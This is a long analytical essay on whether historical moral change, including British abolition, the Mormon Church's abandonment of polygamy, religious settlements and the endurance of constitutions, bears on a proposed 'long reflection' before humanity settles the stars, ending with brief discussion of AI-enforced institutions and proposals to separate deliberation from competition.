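Huemer lists nine issues on which attitudes became more liberal. How unlikely this was to happen by chance depends on whether the changes were independent. If each attitude had been equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, the chance of all nine becoming more liberal would have been 1 in 512. If a single cause had moved them all together, with either direction equally likely, the chance would have been 1 in 2. That cause might be moral truth, but other things could also have moved many attitudes at once.

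### Explanations without moral truth

The Forethought essay offers three explanations for the spread of liberal values. The first is that they spread in a single wave, and different values could easily have spread instead. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. The second is that liberal societies have had an economic advantage, which might disappear once machines could do all the work. The third is that countries have been under pressure to conform for the sake of trade and peace.

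Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that progress has been as steady as it looks. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and it now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Some changes that most people welcome look like losses from particular moral views. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people. Someone who thinks it good to create happy lives could see the absence of those additional people as an enormous loss.

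The historian Christopher Leslie Brown thinks abolition could easily not have happened. As 80,000 Hours summarises his case, people questioned slavery in many civilisations, and slaves sometimes rebelled, but nobody built a lasting moral campaign against it until the British did in the 18th century. If abolition had been inevitable, several such campaigns would probably have arisen independently. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the timing of the British campaign to the American Revolution and its aftermath.

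There was only one such campaign, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that abolition was unlikely. A movement that ends slavery everywhere leaves nothing for a later movement to abolish, and few earlier societies had cheap printing, newspapers and a parliament that ordinary people could petition. If a campaign needed all of these, abolition may have been unlikely for most of history but quite likely once they existed.

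### Why Britain abolished slavery

A small group of campaigners, many of them Quakers, formed a committee in London in 1787 to oppose the slave trade. Within a few years, Parliament was receiving petitions from across the country, and many families had stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how a conservative reaction to the French Revolution then halted the movement for a time. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 voted to end slavery in most of the empire.

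Historians have long disagreed about why Britain gave up slavery. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that it did so because the Caribbean sugar economies were in decline, and that campaigners used moral outrage to hide economic motives. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that Britain had acted against its own economic interests.

Both values and interests seem to have mattered in the British movement against slavery. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Figueroa and Fouka collected about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade and found that parishes sent more as they industrialised. By 1833, an estimated 20 per cent of British men over 15 had signed one. Manufacturers were prominent in the movement and had little to lose from abolition. Only one MP who was a manufacturer had links to Caribbean plantations, compared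 with 30 per cent of MPs who were merchants.

Economic interest can't fully explain which MPs supported abolition. Only 7 per cent of MPs with noble titles had links to slavery, yet as a group they were no more supportive of abolition than the merchants. Manufacturers were also more likely than other MPs to talk about harm and fairness, even in debates about other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka found no evidence that these MPs voted for abolition because they expected to profit from it.

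In this account, Britain could change its laws without people changing their minds, because industry gave money and influence to people who disliked slavery and didn't depend on it. But British mills' demand for cotton also enriched slave owners in the American South, who became more determined to defend slavery. The same economic change strengthened opposite sides in the two countries, so who gained power did not depend on who had the better arguments.

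Enslaved people also made slavery more expensive to keep. In December 1831, tens of thousands of them rebelled in Jamaica. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024, unfinished draft) examines the votes of MPs from 192 English and Welsh boroughs. MPs were more likely to support abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies where revolts had occurred. Leon-Ablan estimates that revolts account for between 37 and 43 of the votes for abolition.

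He attributes this to revolts, which destroyed property and made slaves a worse investment. In Jamaica, the price of slaves fell after a large revolt, exports dropped, and the colony spent more on soldiers and police. Owners then had more reason to accept compensation. They received 20 million pounds, about 5 per cent of Britain's national income at the time. The people they had enslaved received nothing, and most had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices". The government had first wanted the apprenticeships to last 12 years, but they ended in 1838.

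Many owners, then, hadn't come to think slavery was wrong but accepted abolition as a compromise while they could get good terms. However, Leon-Ablan compares places with more and fewer affected slave owners, so his method would not detect the effect if news of a revolt had turned people against slavery equally throughout Britain.

### Anderson on power and moral reasoning

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson concludes from the history of abolition that power makes people worse at judging whether they should have it. She explains in the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson* that powerful people make rules in their own favour and then assume everyone finds those rules acceptable. They can ignore objections from people who have no way to make them listen. Many slave owners sincerely believed they were doing right.

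One of Anderson's examples is John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious but had no scruples about captaining slave ships. He looked back on this with horror only after a movement had begun to challenge the trade. Newton had more than thirty years to think about it, many of them as a clergyman, between leaving the sea in 1754 and publishing his attack on the trade in 1788.

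Even opponents of slavery could be biased. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, thought that women should have equal rights at once because anything less violated their rights. He thought slavery violated rights too, but he would have kept most slaves in bondage for decades to spare their owners from ruin. Anderson attributes the difference to racial bias. Condorcet may also have thought that owners would accept only gradual change, but he did not make equal rights for women wait for their husbands' acceptance.

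Argument alone often led defenders of slavery to invent new justifications for it. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes how the old view of slavery as a tolerable evil broke down, as some Protestants attacked slavery ever more forcefully and others defended it in ever more idealistic terms. American slave owners claimed that their slaves lived better than factory workers in the North. Anderson thinks the best answer to this claim was that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not travel south and ask to become slaves.

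Anderson uses the word "contention" for actions, such as petitions, boycotts, strikes and escapes, that show people reject a rule and make it hard for others to carry on as usual. She compares contention to a double-blind medical trial, in which neither doctors nor patients know who is receiving the real drug. Such a trial can still give a wrong result, but it removes one known source of bias. She adds that people have to try out new rules to learn whether they can live with them. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson studied how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States organised work after slavery. In all three, freed people challenged the terms they were offered and won more freedom than the abstract arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them.

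Critics object that Anderson draws a general rule from very few cases, and that other reforms happened differently. Contention also helps bad causes. Eleven American states left the Union and fought a war rather than risk losing slavery. If people's refusal to accept a rule is evidence against it, then secession was evidence against abolition. Anderson could reply that slaves were resisting other people's power over them, while slave owners were fighting to keep that power. That is a good reply, but it is itself a moral argument, so people need some reflection to tell what a protest shows about right and wrong.

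Her view still raises a problem for leaving moral questions open for centuries. In a speech in 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, refused to argue that slavery was wrong, because everyone already knew being enslaved would be wrong for them. While white Americans debated the question, slavery continued. Keeping a question open favours whoever benefits from present arrangements, unless people stop the disputed practice while they debate it. A pause on settling the stars would hold off one disputed practice, but it would not stop wrongs that are already happening.

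### How Britain spread abolition

British campaigners had no clear plan for ending slavery elsewhere after 1833, according to the Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013). But the British government had already spent decades pressing other states to give up the slave trade, using treaties, money and naval patrols. In 1817, Spain accepted £400,000 and promised to end its trade by 1820, but traders went on supplying slaves to Cuba for decades.

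Under British pressure, Brazil banned the import of slaves in 1831, but then let in hundreds of thousands more. In 1850, British warships entered Brazilian ports and seized slave ships, and Brazil passed a new law and enforced it. The trade almost stopped within a few years. Foreign force had ended it before most of Brazil's elite turned against slavery. Slavery itself lasted until 1888, by which time Brazil had a large abolition movement and slaves were leaving plantations in great numbers.

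This weakens the evidence for Huemer's view. If Britain bribed or forced a dozen governments into banning the slave trade, their bans do not show that each government independently discovered it was wrong. Huemer could fairly reply that the British had to recognise the wrong before they could press anyone else to stop it, but that leaves him with far fewer cases in which moral insight came first.

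The use of force to spread a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, either. The Forethought essay mentions the many peoples who changed their religion after conquest, and the embrace of democracy in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Most people today think at least the change to democracy was for the better. If a belief spread through force, one has to judge it by the arguments for it, because the number of people who hold it is weak evidence for it.

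### The Mormon Church and polygamy

The Mormon Church's change of mind about polygamy shows how a belief can outlast the pressure that produced it. Polygamy was a central religious practice for 19th-century Mormons, and in 1870 thousands of Mormon women met in Salt Lake City to protest against a bill to suppress it. During the 1880s, the federal government imprisoned hundreds of men for living with more than one wife, and Congress passed a law to seize much of the Church's property. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure in May 1890. That September, the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced an end to new plural marriages. He later said that God had shown him what would happen if the practice continued.

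When the Mormon Church gave up polygamy, the change was at first partly conformity, as some leaders secretly allowed new plural marriages for more than a decade. The Church then began to expel people who entered such marriages, and children grew up in a church that condemned the practice. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of it. Utah greatly reduced its penalties for polygamy between consenting adults in 2020, but the Church has not gone back to its old teaching.

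If people in a long reflection suspected that fear had produced an agreement, they would have to lift the penalties for dissent within a few generations to find out. After that, only historical records could show how the agreement began.

Mormons may nevertheless have had good reasons to give up polygamy. Critics then and now have argued that it harms women and leaves many young men without wives. But the government would have seized the property whether or not those arguments were sound. The women's meeting also complicates Anderson's view, since people may defend a practice that others believe harms them. Their protest is evidence that they accepted polygamy, but weaker evidence of what they would have chosen if they had grown up elsewhere.

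### Safety and tribal morality

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that how far people extend moral concern depends partly on their circumstances. They contrast tribal morality, which limits full moral concern to one's own group, with inclusive morality, which extends it to strangers and even to other species. For early humans, strangers could bring violence and disease, but they could also be allies or trading partners. It would have been an advantage to be hostile when strangers seemed dangerous and friendlier when they did not. Buchanan and Powell therefore don't think evolution made people permanently tribal.

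Buchanan and Powell argue that inclusive morality can spread when people are physically secure and see little threat from outsiders. People also need institutions such as courts and markets that make it safe to deal with strangers. Under these conditions, they can safely question their group's rules and respond to arguments against those rules.

The process can also reverse. War, disease or economic collapse may lead people to see outsiders as dangerous again, and a leader can produce the same effect by inventing a threat. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to vermin that spread disease, and Rwandan radio called Tutsis cockroaches before and during the genocide of 1994. Germany had some of the world's best universities when the Nazis took power, so education and a strong intellectual culture were not enough to prevent this reversal.

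Huemer rejects the idea that people have genes that make them liberal when they are safe. He points out that for most of history aristocrats were richer and more secure than anyone else, yet they oppressed everybody else. He also sees no reason why evolution would have produced such genes. Buchanan and Powell's account of early humans offers one, because people who were hostile to harmless strangers would have lost useful allies. Though rich, many aristocrats feared rivals and rebellions. A Jamaican planter, for example, lived among people who had good reason to revolt. Aristocrats also lacked institutions that would have made it safe to treat others as equals.

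Buchanan and Powell's explanation risks fitting any history, because someone looking back may always find some threat behind a relapse and some kind of safety behind a reform. To test it, researchers would need to measure how threatened people felt without knowing what happened next. Some cases, such as Britain's ban on the slave trade, don't fit easily. Parliament passed the ban in 1807, in the middle of a long war against Napoleon. Buchanan and Powell could say that Britons felt threatened by the French rather than by Africans, but then general insecurity would matter less than whom people fear.

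If the theory is broadly right, a long reflection would have one great advantage, because it would start only after humanity had become safe from extinction. But people who are safe from extinction can still fear their neighbours, and factions would have reason to encourage that fear. If an inclusive society had a 5 per cent chance of turning tribal in each generation, and a tribal one had a 20 per cent chance of recovering, society would be tribal for about 80 of the 400 generations in a 10,000-year reflection. Recovery would take five generations on average, but people who felt threatened might take an irreversible step before then.

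It is less clear that people in safe conditions are closer to the moral truth. An anti-realist could say that safety and fear simply produce different values. However, when the threat is invented, hostility to outsiders rests on a factual mistake. People's idealised values would then be more inclusive than their actual values, whether or not there are moral truths.

### Conflict as a way to find mistakes

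If Anderson is right, preventing political conflict during the reflection might also prevent people from finding some of their worst mistakes. Suppose humanity enforces its ban on interstellar settlement by keeping half a million guards and their families at remote launch sites for generations. Philosophers on Earth who have never met a guard consider the arrangement and decide that the sacrifice is fair. If the guards went on strike, the philosophers would learn that the people making the sacrifice did not accept it, and everyone would have a reason to listen. If the authorities treated every strike as an attack on the truce, the injustice could last for thousands of years.

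Conflict would provide this information, but the result of a strike depends on how much damage the strikers can do as well as on how badly others treat them. The guards could demand far more than fair treatment, because humanity would depend on them to keep the peace. Another group might suffer much more but get nothing by striking, because nobody needed its work. Ord wants to avoid letting the balance of power settle disputes in this way.

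The risks protesters take can be better evidence of how strongly they object than the results they achieve. After the Jamaican revolt of 1831, the colonial authorities executed more than 300 people. Slaves who rebelled knew the danger, and their willingness to rebel anyway was powerful evidence against the claim that they were content. But fanatics take great risks too, so a willingness to suffer for a cause doesn't show that people are right.

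It also matters who starts the conflict. Anderson thinks the challenge has to come from people with little power. The Red Guards of the Cultural Revolution also disrupted ordinary life in the name of the oppressed, but they had the backing of the most powerful man in China, and their victims could not safely answer back. Such a movement makes moral mistakes harder to find because it silences the people who could point them out.

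### Beings who cannot protest

Victims don't always have to resist before others will help them. Sympathy and argument can extend moral concern even to beings who can't organise or speak, such as animals. Parliament passed a law against the cruel treatment of cattle in 1822. Two years later, William Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign against slavery in Parliament, helped found a society to prevent cruelty to animals.

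These protections have done much less for animals whose suffering is profitable. People now kill about 200 million chickens a day, most of them raised on factory farms. Animal Charity Evaluators compares the campaign for farmed animals with British abolition because both had to persuade people with little or no personal connection to the victims. In both cases, many people benefited from the practice, but few thought society would collapse without it. In the American South, by contrast, many white people expected abolition to be a catastrophe. The comparison with Britain is somewhat encouraging. But if Leon-Ablan is right, slave revolts did much to change the votes of MPs whose constituents owned slaves, and chickens can't make farming them more expensive by revolting.

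Protest provides information and pressure, and animals can provide some of the information without protesting. Researchers have found that hens will push through heavy doors to reach a nest before laying an egg. The hens show what they want by their behaviour, just as slaves showed what they wanted by escaping to the North. But farmers lose nothing by ignoring this evidence, so other people have to apply the pressure or make the change cheaper, for example by paying farmers to stop, as Parliament paid slave owners.

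With artificial minds, a society could lack even the information that protests provide. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people may be able to design digital minds that never complain and that enjoy serving them, although their servitude might still be wrong. If it were wrong, a society that waited for protests would never correct it. To recognize the mistake, the society would have to rely on the kind of abstract moral reasoning that Anderson thinks is too weak on its own.

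Future people can't protest today, but a long reflection would help some of them. Someone born in its third millennium could object to a rule made in its first, and the rule could still be changed. She could do nothing about an irreversible decision.

Waiting would not help the people whose existence depends on the decision. If humanity settled the stars and the colonists were miserable, they could complain, but too late to undo the settlement. If humanity banned settlement and so prevented trillions of happy lives, the people who might have lived them would never exist to object.

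## The record of constitutions and settlements meant to last

People born in the third millennium of a long reflection could change a rule made in the first millennium only if the institutions for changing it still existed. The oldest written national constitution still in force, that of the United States, dates from 1789. Some religious settlements and creeds have lasted longer. Their histories show how a truce can become a shared principle, and how people have harmed one another to keep an agreement in place.

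### How long constitutions last

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) studies the world's constitutions since 1789 and finds that only half last more than 19 years. It counts a constitution as ended when a government suspends it or replaces it without following that constitution's amendment procedure. By this definition, the Americans who wrote the Constitution of 1789 replaced the Articles of Confederation, because they ignored the Articles' rules for amendment. South Koreans have overhauled their constitution several times, but they did it by amendment.

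An early draft of the research, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), covers 792 constitutions. Governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. About 7 per cent lasted less than two years, and 19 per cent were expected to last 50. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe and about 12 in Latin America. In *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, Jones (2025) found a wider gap, with averages of 43 years in Western Europe and North America and 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

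A country can replace its constitution and keep much of what the old one said. Elkins and his colleagues compared 92 features of each new constitution with the one before and found a moderate correlation of 0.53. But if a truce on settling the stars lapsed for a few years between one world constitution and the next, restoring it would not bring back the ships launched in the meantime.

### What helps them survive

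Nobody outside a country enforces its constitution. If a president cancels an election, a general or judge who resists alone may go to prison, but the president will probably fail if most generals and judges resist together. A written rule helps them do so because everyone can recognise the breach and expect others to recognise it too. Humanity would be in the same position during a long reflection, because no outside power could enforce its truce.

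Elkins and his colleagues link a constitution's survival to three features, which Friedman (2014) summarises in *The Endurance of State Constitutions* as inclusion, flexibility and specificity. Inclusion means many groups help to write and approve the constitution, so they know what is in it and have a reason to defend it. Flexibility means people can adapt it, by formal amendment or through the courts, without replacing it. Specificity means it covers many topics in detail, which leaves less room for dispute about what counts as a breach.

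Flexibility had one of the largest effects on how long a constitution lasted in the 2007 draft. A constitution that was much easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was much harder to amend. Public approval of a new constitution helped it last in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum shows little about consent. Elkins and his colleagues had expected long, detailed constitutions to fail sooner but found they lasted slightly longer.

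Norway's constitution of 1814 has all three features. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, note that 37 of the 112 men who adopted it were peasants, and that it was long and detailed for its time. One parliament can propose an amendment, and after an election a later one can pass it with a two-thirds vote. Norwegians have made 316 amendments, turning a monarchy in which only property owners and officials could vote into a parliamentary democracy. The document has survived partly because its content has changed so much, which makes its age poor evidence that Norwegians still hold the values of 1814.

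New Hampshire offers a comparison within one state. Its constitution of 1776 was very short, had no procedure for amendment and never went to the voters. It lasted eight years. Voters in town meetings then rejected several drafts of a replacement before accepting the one that took effect in 1784, which provided for a new convention every seven years. That constitution is still in force. But New Hampshire adopted the 1776 version only for the war with Britain, so its early end isn't surprising.

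It is also hard to know whether these features cause constitutions to last. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that a detailed text is partly a sign that the parties already trusted each other enough to agree on details. If so, adding detail to an agreement between enemies might achieve little. The United States Constitution, the most famous survivor, doesn't fit the pattern either. In the chapter *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, Elkins and his colleagues describe it as low on all three features, and compare it to a woman who smoked until she was 117 and lived to 122. An article in Princeton Alumni Weekly attributes constitutional survival partly to luck, since the United States might have failed early if it had had powerful enemies on its borders.

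If the pattern holds for humanity as a whole, a ban on sending any craft out of the solar system would be easier to defend than a ban on "irreversible steps", because people could agree at once that a launch had broken it. Inclusion would be harder to achieve. The founders could consult everyone alive, but nearly everyone who lived under the agreement would be born later, and would gain a stake in it only if they could change it.

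### The chance of lasting for centuries

Ginsburg and Melton describe 19 years as the average lifespan of a constitution. If the yearly risk of ending were constant, that average would imply a risk of about 5 per cent a year and a chance of lasting 300 years of e^(−300/19), or about 1 in 7 million. If 19 years is instead the age that half of constitutions reach, the chance is about 1 in 57,000. A constitution would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 per cent, roughly 75 times lower than 5 per cent, to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, and about 0.007 per cent to have an even chance of lasting 10,000.

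Real constitutions don't face a constant risk of ending. If they did, and lasted 19 years on average, only 7 per cent would reach the age of 50, but the 2007 draft puts the figure at 19 per cent. One likely reason is that some constitutions are much more durable than others. Suppose that nine in ten last an average of 10 years and the rest an average of 100. The overall average is still 19 years, but about 1 in 200 will reach 300 years, because nearly all the old ones are durable ones.

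People may also grow attached to a constitution as it ages. In the blog post *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins reports that a constitution's risk of death peaks at about 2.7 per cent a year at age 15 and falls to about 2 per cent by age 50. Both rates are well below what an average lifespan of 19 years implies, so the downward trend is more informative than the exact numbers. Even the lower risk would be far too high for a constitution to be likely to last through a long reflection. If 19 per cent of constitutions reached 50 and then faced a steady risk of 2 per cent a year, about 1 in 800 would reach 300 years and about one in a billion would reach 1,000.

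### How a truce can become a principle

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked what makes an agreement last between people who will never share a religion or a philosophy. He contrasted a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it prudent, with an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. People in an overlapping consensus will therefore go on supporting those principles even if they become strong enough to impose their own views.

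Europe's wars of religion produced several truces of the weaker kind. In 1598, after more than thirty years of civil war, Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes, which gave Protestants limited freedom of worship and let them keep fortified towns. Royal armies broke the Protestants' military power in the 1620s, leaving them dependent on the goodwill of kings who no longer had to fear them. Louis XIV ended the truce in 1685, after 87 years, by revoking the edict, and well over 100,000 Protestants fled the country.

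The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, made religious toleration in Germany depend less on which side was stronger. In most territories, it fixed the rights of each church as they had stood in 1624, so a prince who converted could no longer make his subjects convert too. On religious questions, the Catholic and Protestant members of the imperial parliament each had to agree as a group, so neither side could outvote the other. Many people obeyed these rules while still believing that their neighbours were damned, and the rules lasted in outline until the Holy Roman Empire ended in 1806.

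Rawls thought that a truce could grow into an overlapping consensus. People first accept toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless war. Few have worked out everything their religion implies, so they can come to value the peace without feeling that they have betrayed their faith. When they later notice a conflict between toleration and their doctrine, some revise the doctrine. Politicians who need votes from other churches also learn to argue in terms that outsiders can accept.

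The Catholic Church eventually accepted religious freedom as a matter of doctrine. In 1864, Pope Pius IX condemned the claim that everyone is free to adopt whatever religion he thinks true. In 1965, the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a right founded on human dignity. Two years later, Francisco Franco's government in Spain gave more rights to Protestants, a minority too small to have forced it to. This is consistent with the Church having come to support toleration for moral reasons. But the Church also had practical reasons, since it had lost much of its power to coerce and needed religious freedom for Catholics under communist governments. The change also came more than 300 years after the Peace of Westphalia, so the truce had to last that long without the support of Church doctrine.

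The political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, doubt that an overlapping consensus can include people who disagree deeply. They discuss the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's example of four groups that support religious toleration for different reasons. One believes that each person must answer to God for her own faith, and another that force can't change beliefs. A third values autonomy, and a fourth values individuality and the free exchange of ideas. Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that all four are already liberals. Waldron thinks the four would want different kinds of toleration, and that the differences would appear in exactly the disputes toleration was meant to settle.

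A ban on settling the stars could have the same weakness. Suppose one group supports it to protect untouched worlds and another because it fears war between colonies. They agree on every case they have considered, but then someone proposes sending unmanned machines to mine a distant planet. The first group thinks the ban is meant to prevent this, while the second sees no danger in it.

### Who is left out

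The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks the search for a rational consensus is a threat to democracy. In her view, serious conflict is a permanent part of politics, and people who claim to have reasoned their way past it have usually excluded someone and called that person unreasonable. She would prefer opponents to accept each other as legitimate adversaries and keep fighting for their views.

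The settlements that lasted longest give some support to the view that lasting agreement depends on leaving some people out. The Peace of Westphalia protected Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists, but not Anabaptists or Jews. Norway's founders, whom Ginsburg and Melton praise for including so many groups, barred Jews and Jesuits from the country. Parliament lifted the ban on Jews in 1851 and the ban on Jesuits only in 1956. Dryzek and Niemeyer find a similar problem in Rawls's theory. Rawls counts people as reasonable only if they accept basic liberal principles, so all the reasonable people in his theory agree on those principles by definition.

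However, Mouffe also wants to exclude some views. She says people should challenge differences that involve subordinating others, and to do this they need some shared idea of what subordination is. Norway also lifted its ban on Jews by amending its constitution, after three failed votes, so people corrected the exclusion through the settlement's own procedures. The correction took 37 years, and the people the ban harmed most could not vote on it or even live in the country.

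### Agreement about what deserves weight

Dryzek and Niemeyer think people can keep disagreeing while sharing a meta-consensus, or agreement on what is legitimate. They illustrate it with a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in northern Australia.

| Group | Most important value | Belief about the road | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The local community | It helps the community | Keep it |
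| Preservationists | The environment | It harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | It helps the environment, for example by attracting tourists who come to care about it | Keep it |

The optimists share their main value with the preservationists but want the same policy as the pragmatists. All three groups could still reach a normative meta-consensus by accepting that both the forest and the community deserve weight. They would reach an epistemic meta-consensus if each accepted that the others' beliefs about the road were credible. They would reach a preference meta-consensus if they agreed on which policies were acceptable and how to compare them, for instance by how much traffic each would allow. This kind of agreement can stop majority votes from cycling among the options.

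A jury of 12 citizens discussed the road. At first, no more than four jurors favoured any one of the five options, but by the end seven wanted to close the road. No juror was hostile to the forest or the community, before or after the discussion. They had assumed that one could gain only at the other's expense, and came to see that this was not always so.

A harder case comes from Colorado, where 60 to 70 people met for months to advise the state on preventing AIDS. They included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who were campaigning against gay rights. The activists insisted that AIDS was a public health issue, and the Christians insisted that it was a moral one. Neither side converted the other. They eventually agreed that prevention had to suit communities with a range of moral views, and each side accepted measures it disliked. The state could offer both moral education in schools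 and sexually explicit material for gay men.

An agreement of this kind requires people to give up much less than convergence does. It may also last longer than an ordinary compromise, because the losing side knows that its values still count and that it may win the next vote. Neither case shows that it does last longer, since the researchers observed how people reached an agreement, not how long they kept it. In the dispute over space, someone who thinks that every year of delay is a moral catastrophe might refuse to accept waiting as a legitimate option.

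### The Nicene Creed

Church councils have produced agreements far older than any constitution now in force. In 325, the Roman emperor Constantine called more than 200 bishops to Nicaea, in what is now Turkey, to settle a dispute about Jesus. Arius, a priest from Alexandria, taught that God the Father had created the Son, who therefore had a beginning. The bishops declared instead that the Son was "of one substance" with the Father. All but two of them signed, and Constantine sent those two into exile with Arius. Most Christians today belong to churches that profess a creed based on that declaration.

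Bishops went on arguing for more than fifty years after the vote, and Constantine's son Constantius II supported the opponents of Nicaea. In 360, a council in Constantinople approved a creed that called the Son only "like" the Father.

Argument helped revive the Nicene view because part of the dispute had been a misunderstanding. Many eastern bishops had rejected the phrase "one substance" because they thought it made the Father and the Son a single person. In the 360s and 370s, Basil of Caesarea and his allies distinguished one divine substance from three divine persons, and many former opponents found they could accept the phrase.

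In 380 the emperor Theodosius I ordered his subjects to adopt the Nicene faith, and he handed the churches over to bishops who agreed with it. The Gothic peoples provide a rough comparison, because they had become Christians while the rival creed had official support, and many of them later lived under their own kings. The Visigoths kept the rival creed for another two centuries, giving it up only after their king in Spain, Reccared, converted in 587. This suggests that argument alone would not have brought everyone to the same view, and that rulers often decided which creed survived.

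Schism made the agreement that remained in the church look more complete than it was. In 451, the Council of Chalcedon declared that Christ was one person with two natures, divine and human. Many Christians in Egypt, Syria and Armenia refused to accept this. Later emperors tried for almost two centuries to persuade or force them, until Arab armies conquered Egypt and Syria and the emperors could no longer reach the dissenters. The Coptic, Syriac Orthodox and Armenian churches reject Chalcedon to this day. When dissenters leave, those who remain are unanimous even though nobody has changed their mind. A long reflection could not settle its main dispute this way, because people who left to form their own society among the stars would be doing what the ban was meant to prevent.

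The churches that reject Chalcedon still profess the creed of Nicaea, although no Roman emperor has been able to enforce it in Egypt or Syria for nearly 1,400 years. Education and ritual are the most likely explanation. Converts learned a creed before baptism, congregations came to recite it together, and parents taught it to their children. But people can recite a creed without believing it. In a 2022 survey by Lifeway Research, more than half of American adults agreed that Jesus was the first and greatest being created by God, which is close to what Arius taught. Many had probably never thought about the question, so the result is better evidence that they know little about the doctrine than that they considered and rejected it.

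Argument became useful again after coercion ended. In 1973, Pope Paul VI and the Coptic pope, Shenouda III, signed a statement of what both churches believe about Christ. It avoided the words that had divided them since 451, about 1,500 years earlier. Theologians on both sides now think their predecessors were often expressing the same belief in different terms, but the churches are still separate.

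### Durability against correction

The methods that kept the creed in place also made it harder to discover whether it was wrong. Constantine ordered people to burn Arius's books and threatened to execute anyone who hid them. Historians now know his ideas largely from quotations chosen by his enemies. If a long reflection protected its conclusions this way, someone who wanted to reopen a question a thousand years later might not be able to find the best case for the losing side.

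Measures that make a consensus last also prolong its mistakes. Suppose that in each century people have a 10 per cent chance of correcting a mistaken consensus and a 2 per cent chance of abandoning a correct one. In the long run, they will hold the correct view about five sixths of the time, and a mistake will last ten centuries on average. Now suppose that censorship and strict schooling cut both chances to a tenth. People will still be right about five sixths of the time in the very long run, but the average mistake will last 100 centuries, the full length of a 10,000-year reflection. In this example, durability is valuable only if the consensus was right to begin with.

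It would be much better to prevent only the bad changes. If people became ten times less likely to abandon a correct view, but just as likely to correct a mistake, they would be right about 98 per cent of the time. A rule against threats and forgery might have this effect, because it would stop people from winning by force or fraud but not by argument. A rule against "dangerous ideas" would not, because the officials enforcing it would tend to see any good argument against their own views as dangerous. High voting thresholds also block good changes as well as bad ones, as Hanson's point about vetoes shows.

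As Elkins and colleagues recount in their introduction, Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that the dead should not govern the living, and proposed that every constitution lapse after 19 years, a figure he took from actuarial tables. Madison saw more value in a constitution that lasted. In a long reflection, regular expiry would suit the conclusions, which later generations ought to examine for themselves, better than the ban on irreversible steps, which each renewal vote would put at risk.

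Until now, nobody has had the means to make an agreement permanent. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, another essay in the Forethought series, MacAskill disputes what many people infer from this, that the effects of anything done today will eventually fade unless humanity goes extinct. He thinks several developments with extremely lasting effects are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive: institutions enforced by advanced AI, a global concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He also mentions the design of new kinds of being and people's ability to alter themselves permanently. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

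AI systems could remove many of the usual causes of constitutional failure. Constitutions often fail when an ambitious leader breaks the rules, a new leader takes over, or the country loses a war. Human judges and soldiers also die, take bribes and gradually reinterpret old words. Copies of an AI system could all keep the same instructions and check one another for changes. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that institutions built on such systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. An institution would have an even chance of lasting one million years if its yearly risk of failure were about 1 in 1.4 million. Nobody has tested such an institution, and the argument assumes that designers can build AI systems that follow their instructions faithfully.

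An AI system could also enforce a constitution that allowed amendments, but the founders would have to specify what counted as a valid amendment. Norway's constitution forbids any amendment that contradicts its principles or alters its spirit. Norway's founders had barred Jews from the country in the same article that made Lutheranism the state religion, so an enforcer that read "spirit" as they did might have blocked the 1851 amendment that lifted the ban. Parliament could pass that amendment because its members were free to decide what the spirit of the constitution allowed.

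## Proposals for protecting reflection from faction and power

A constitution may preserve a truce, but factions that respect the truce can still compete to influence what everyone else concludes. Several philosophers and AI researchers have proposed ways to stop the winners of that competition from deciding what humanity does with the future.

### Letting AI systems compete while people think

Competition can change how people live without anyone choosing the result. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* gives the example of farming. Early farmers had more disease than foragers, and slavery spread with farming, but farming populations grew faster and could win wars because they had more people. Farmers replaced foragers across most of the world. In a long reflection, the values that spread might similarly be those that helped people grow rich or win wars.

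In 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed separating deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes thinking about what one wants, learning from others and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. In his example, two characters, Alice and Bob, could stop competing until they have finished thinking. But they would have to give up both fighting and any economic development that might put one of them ahead later, which Christiano thinks is a lot to ask.

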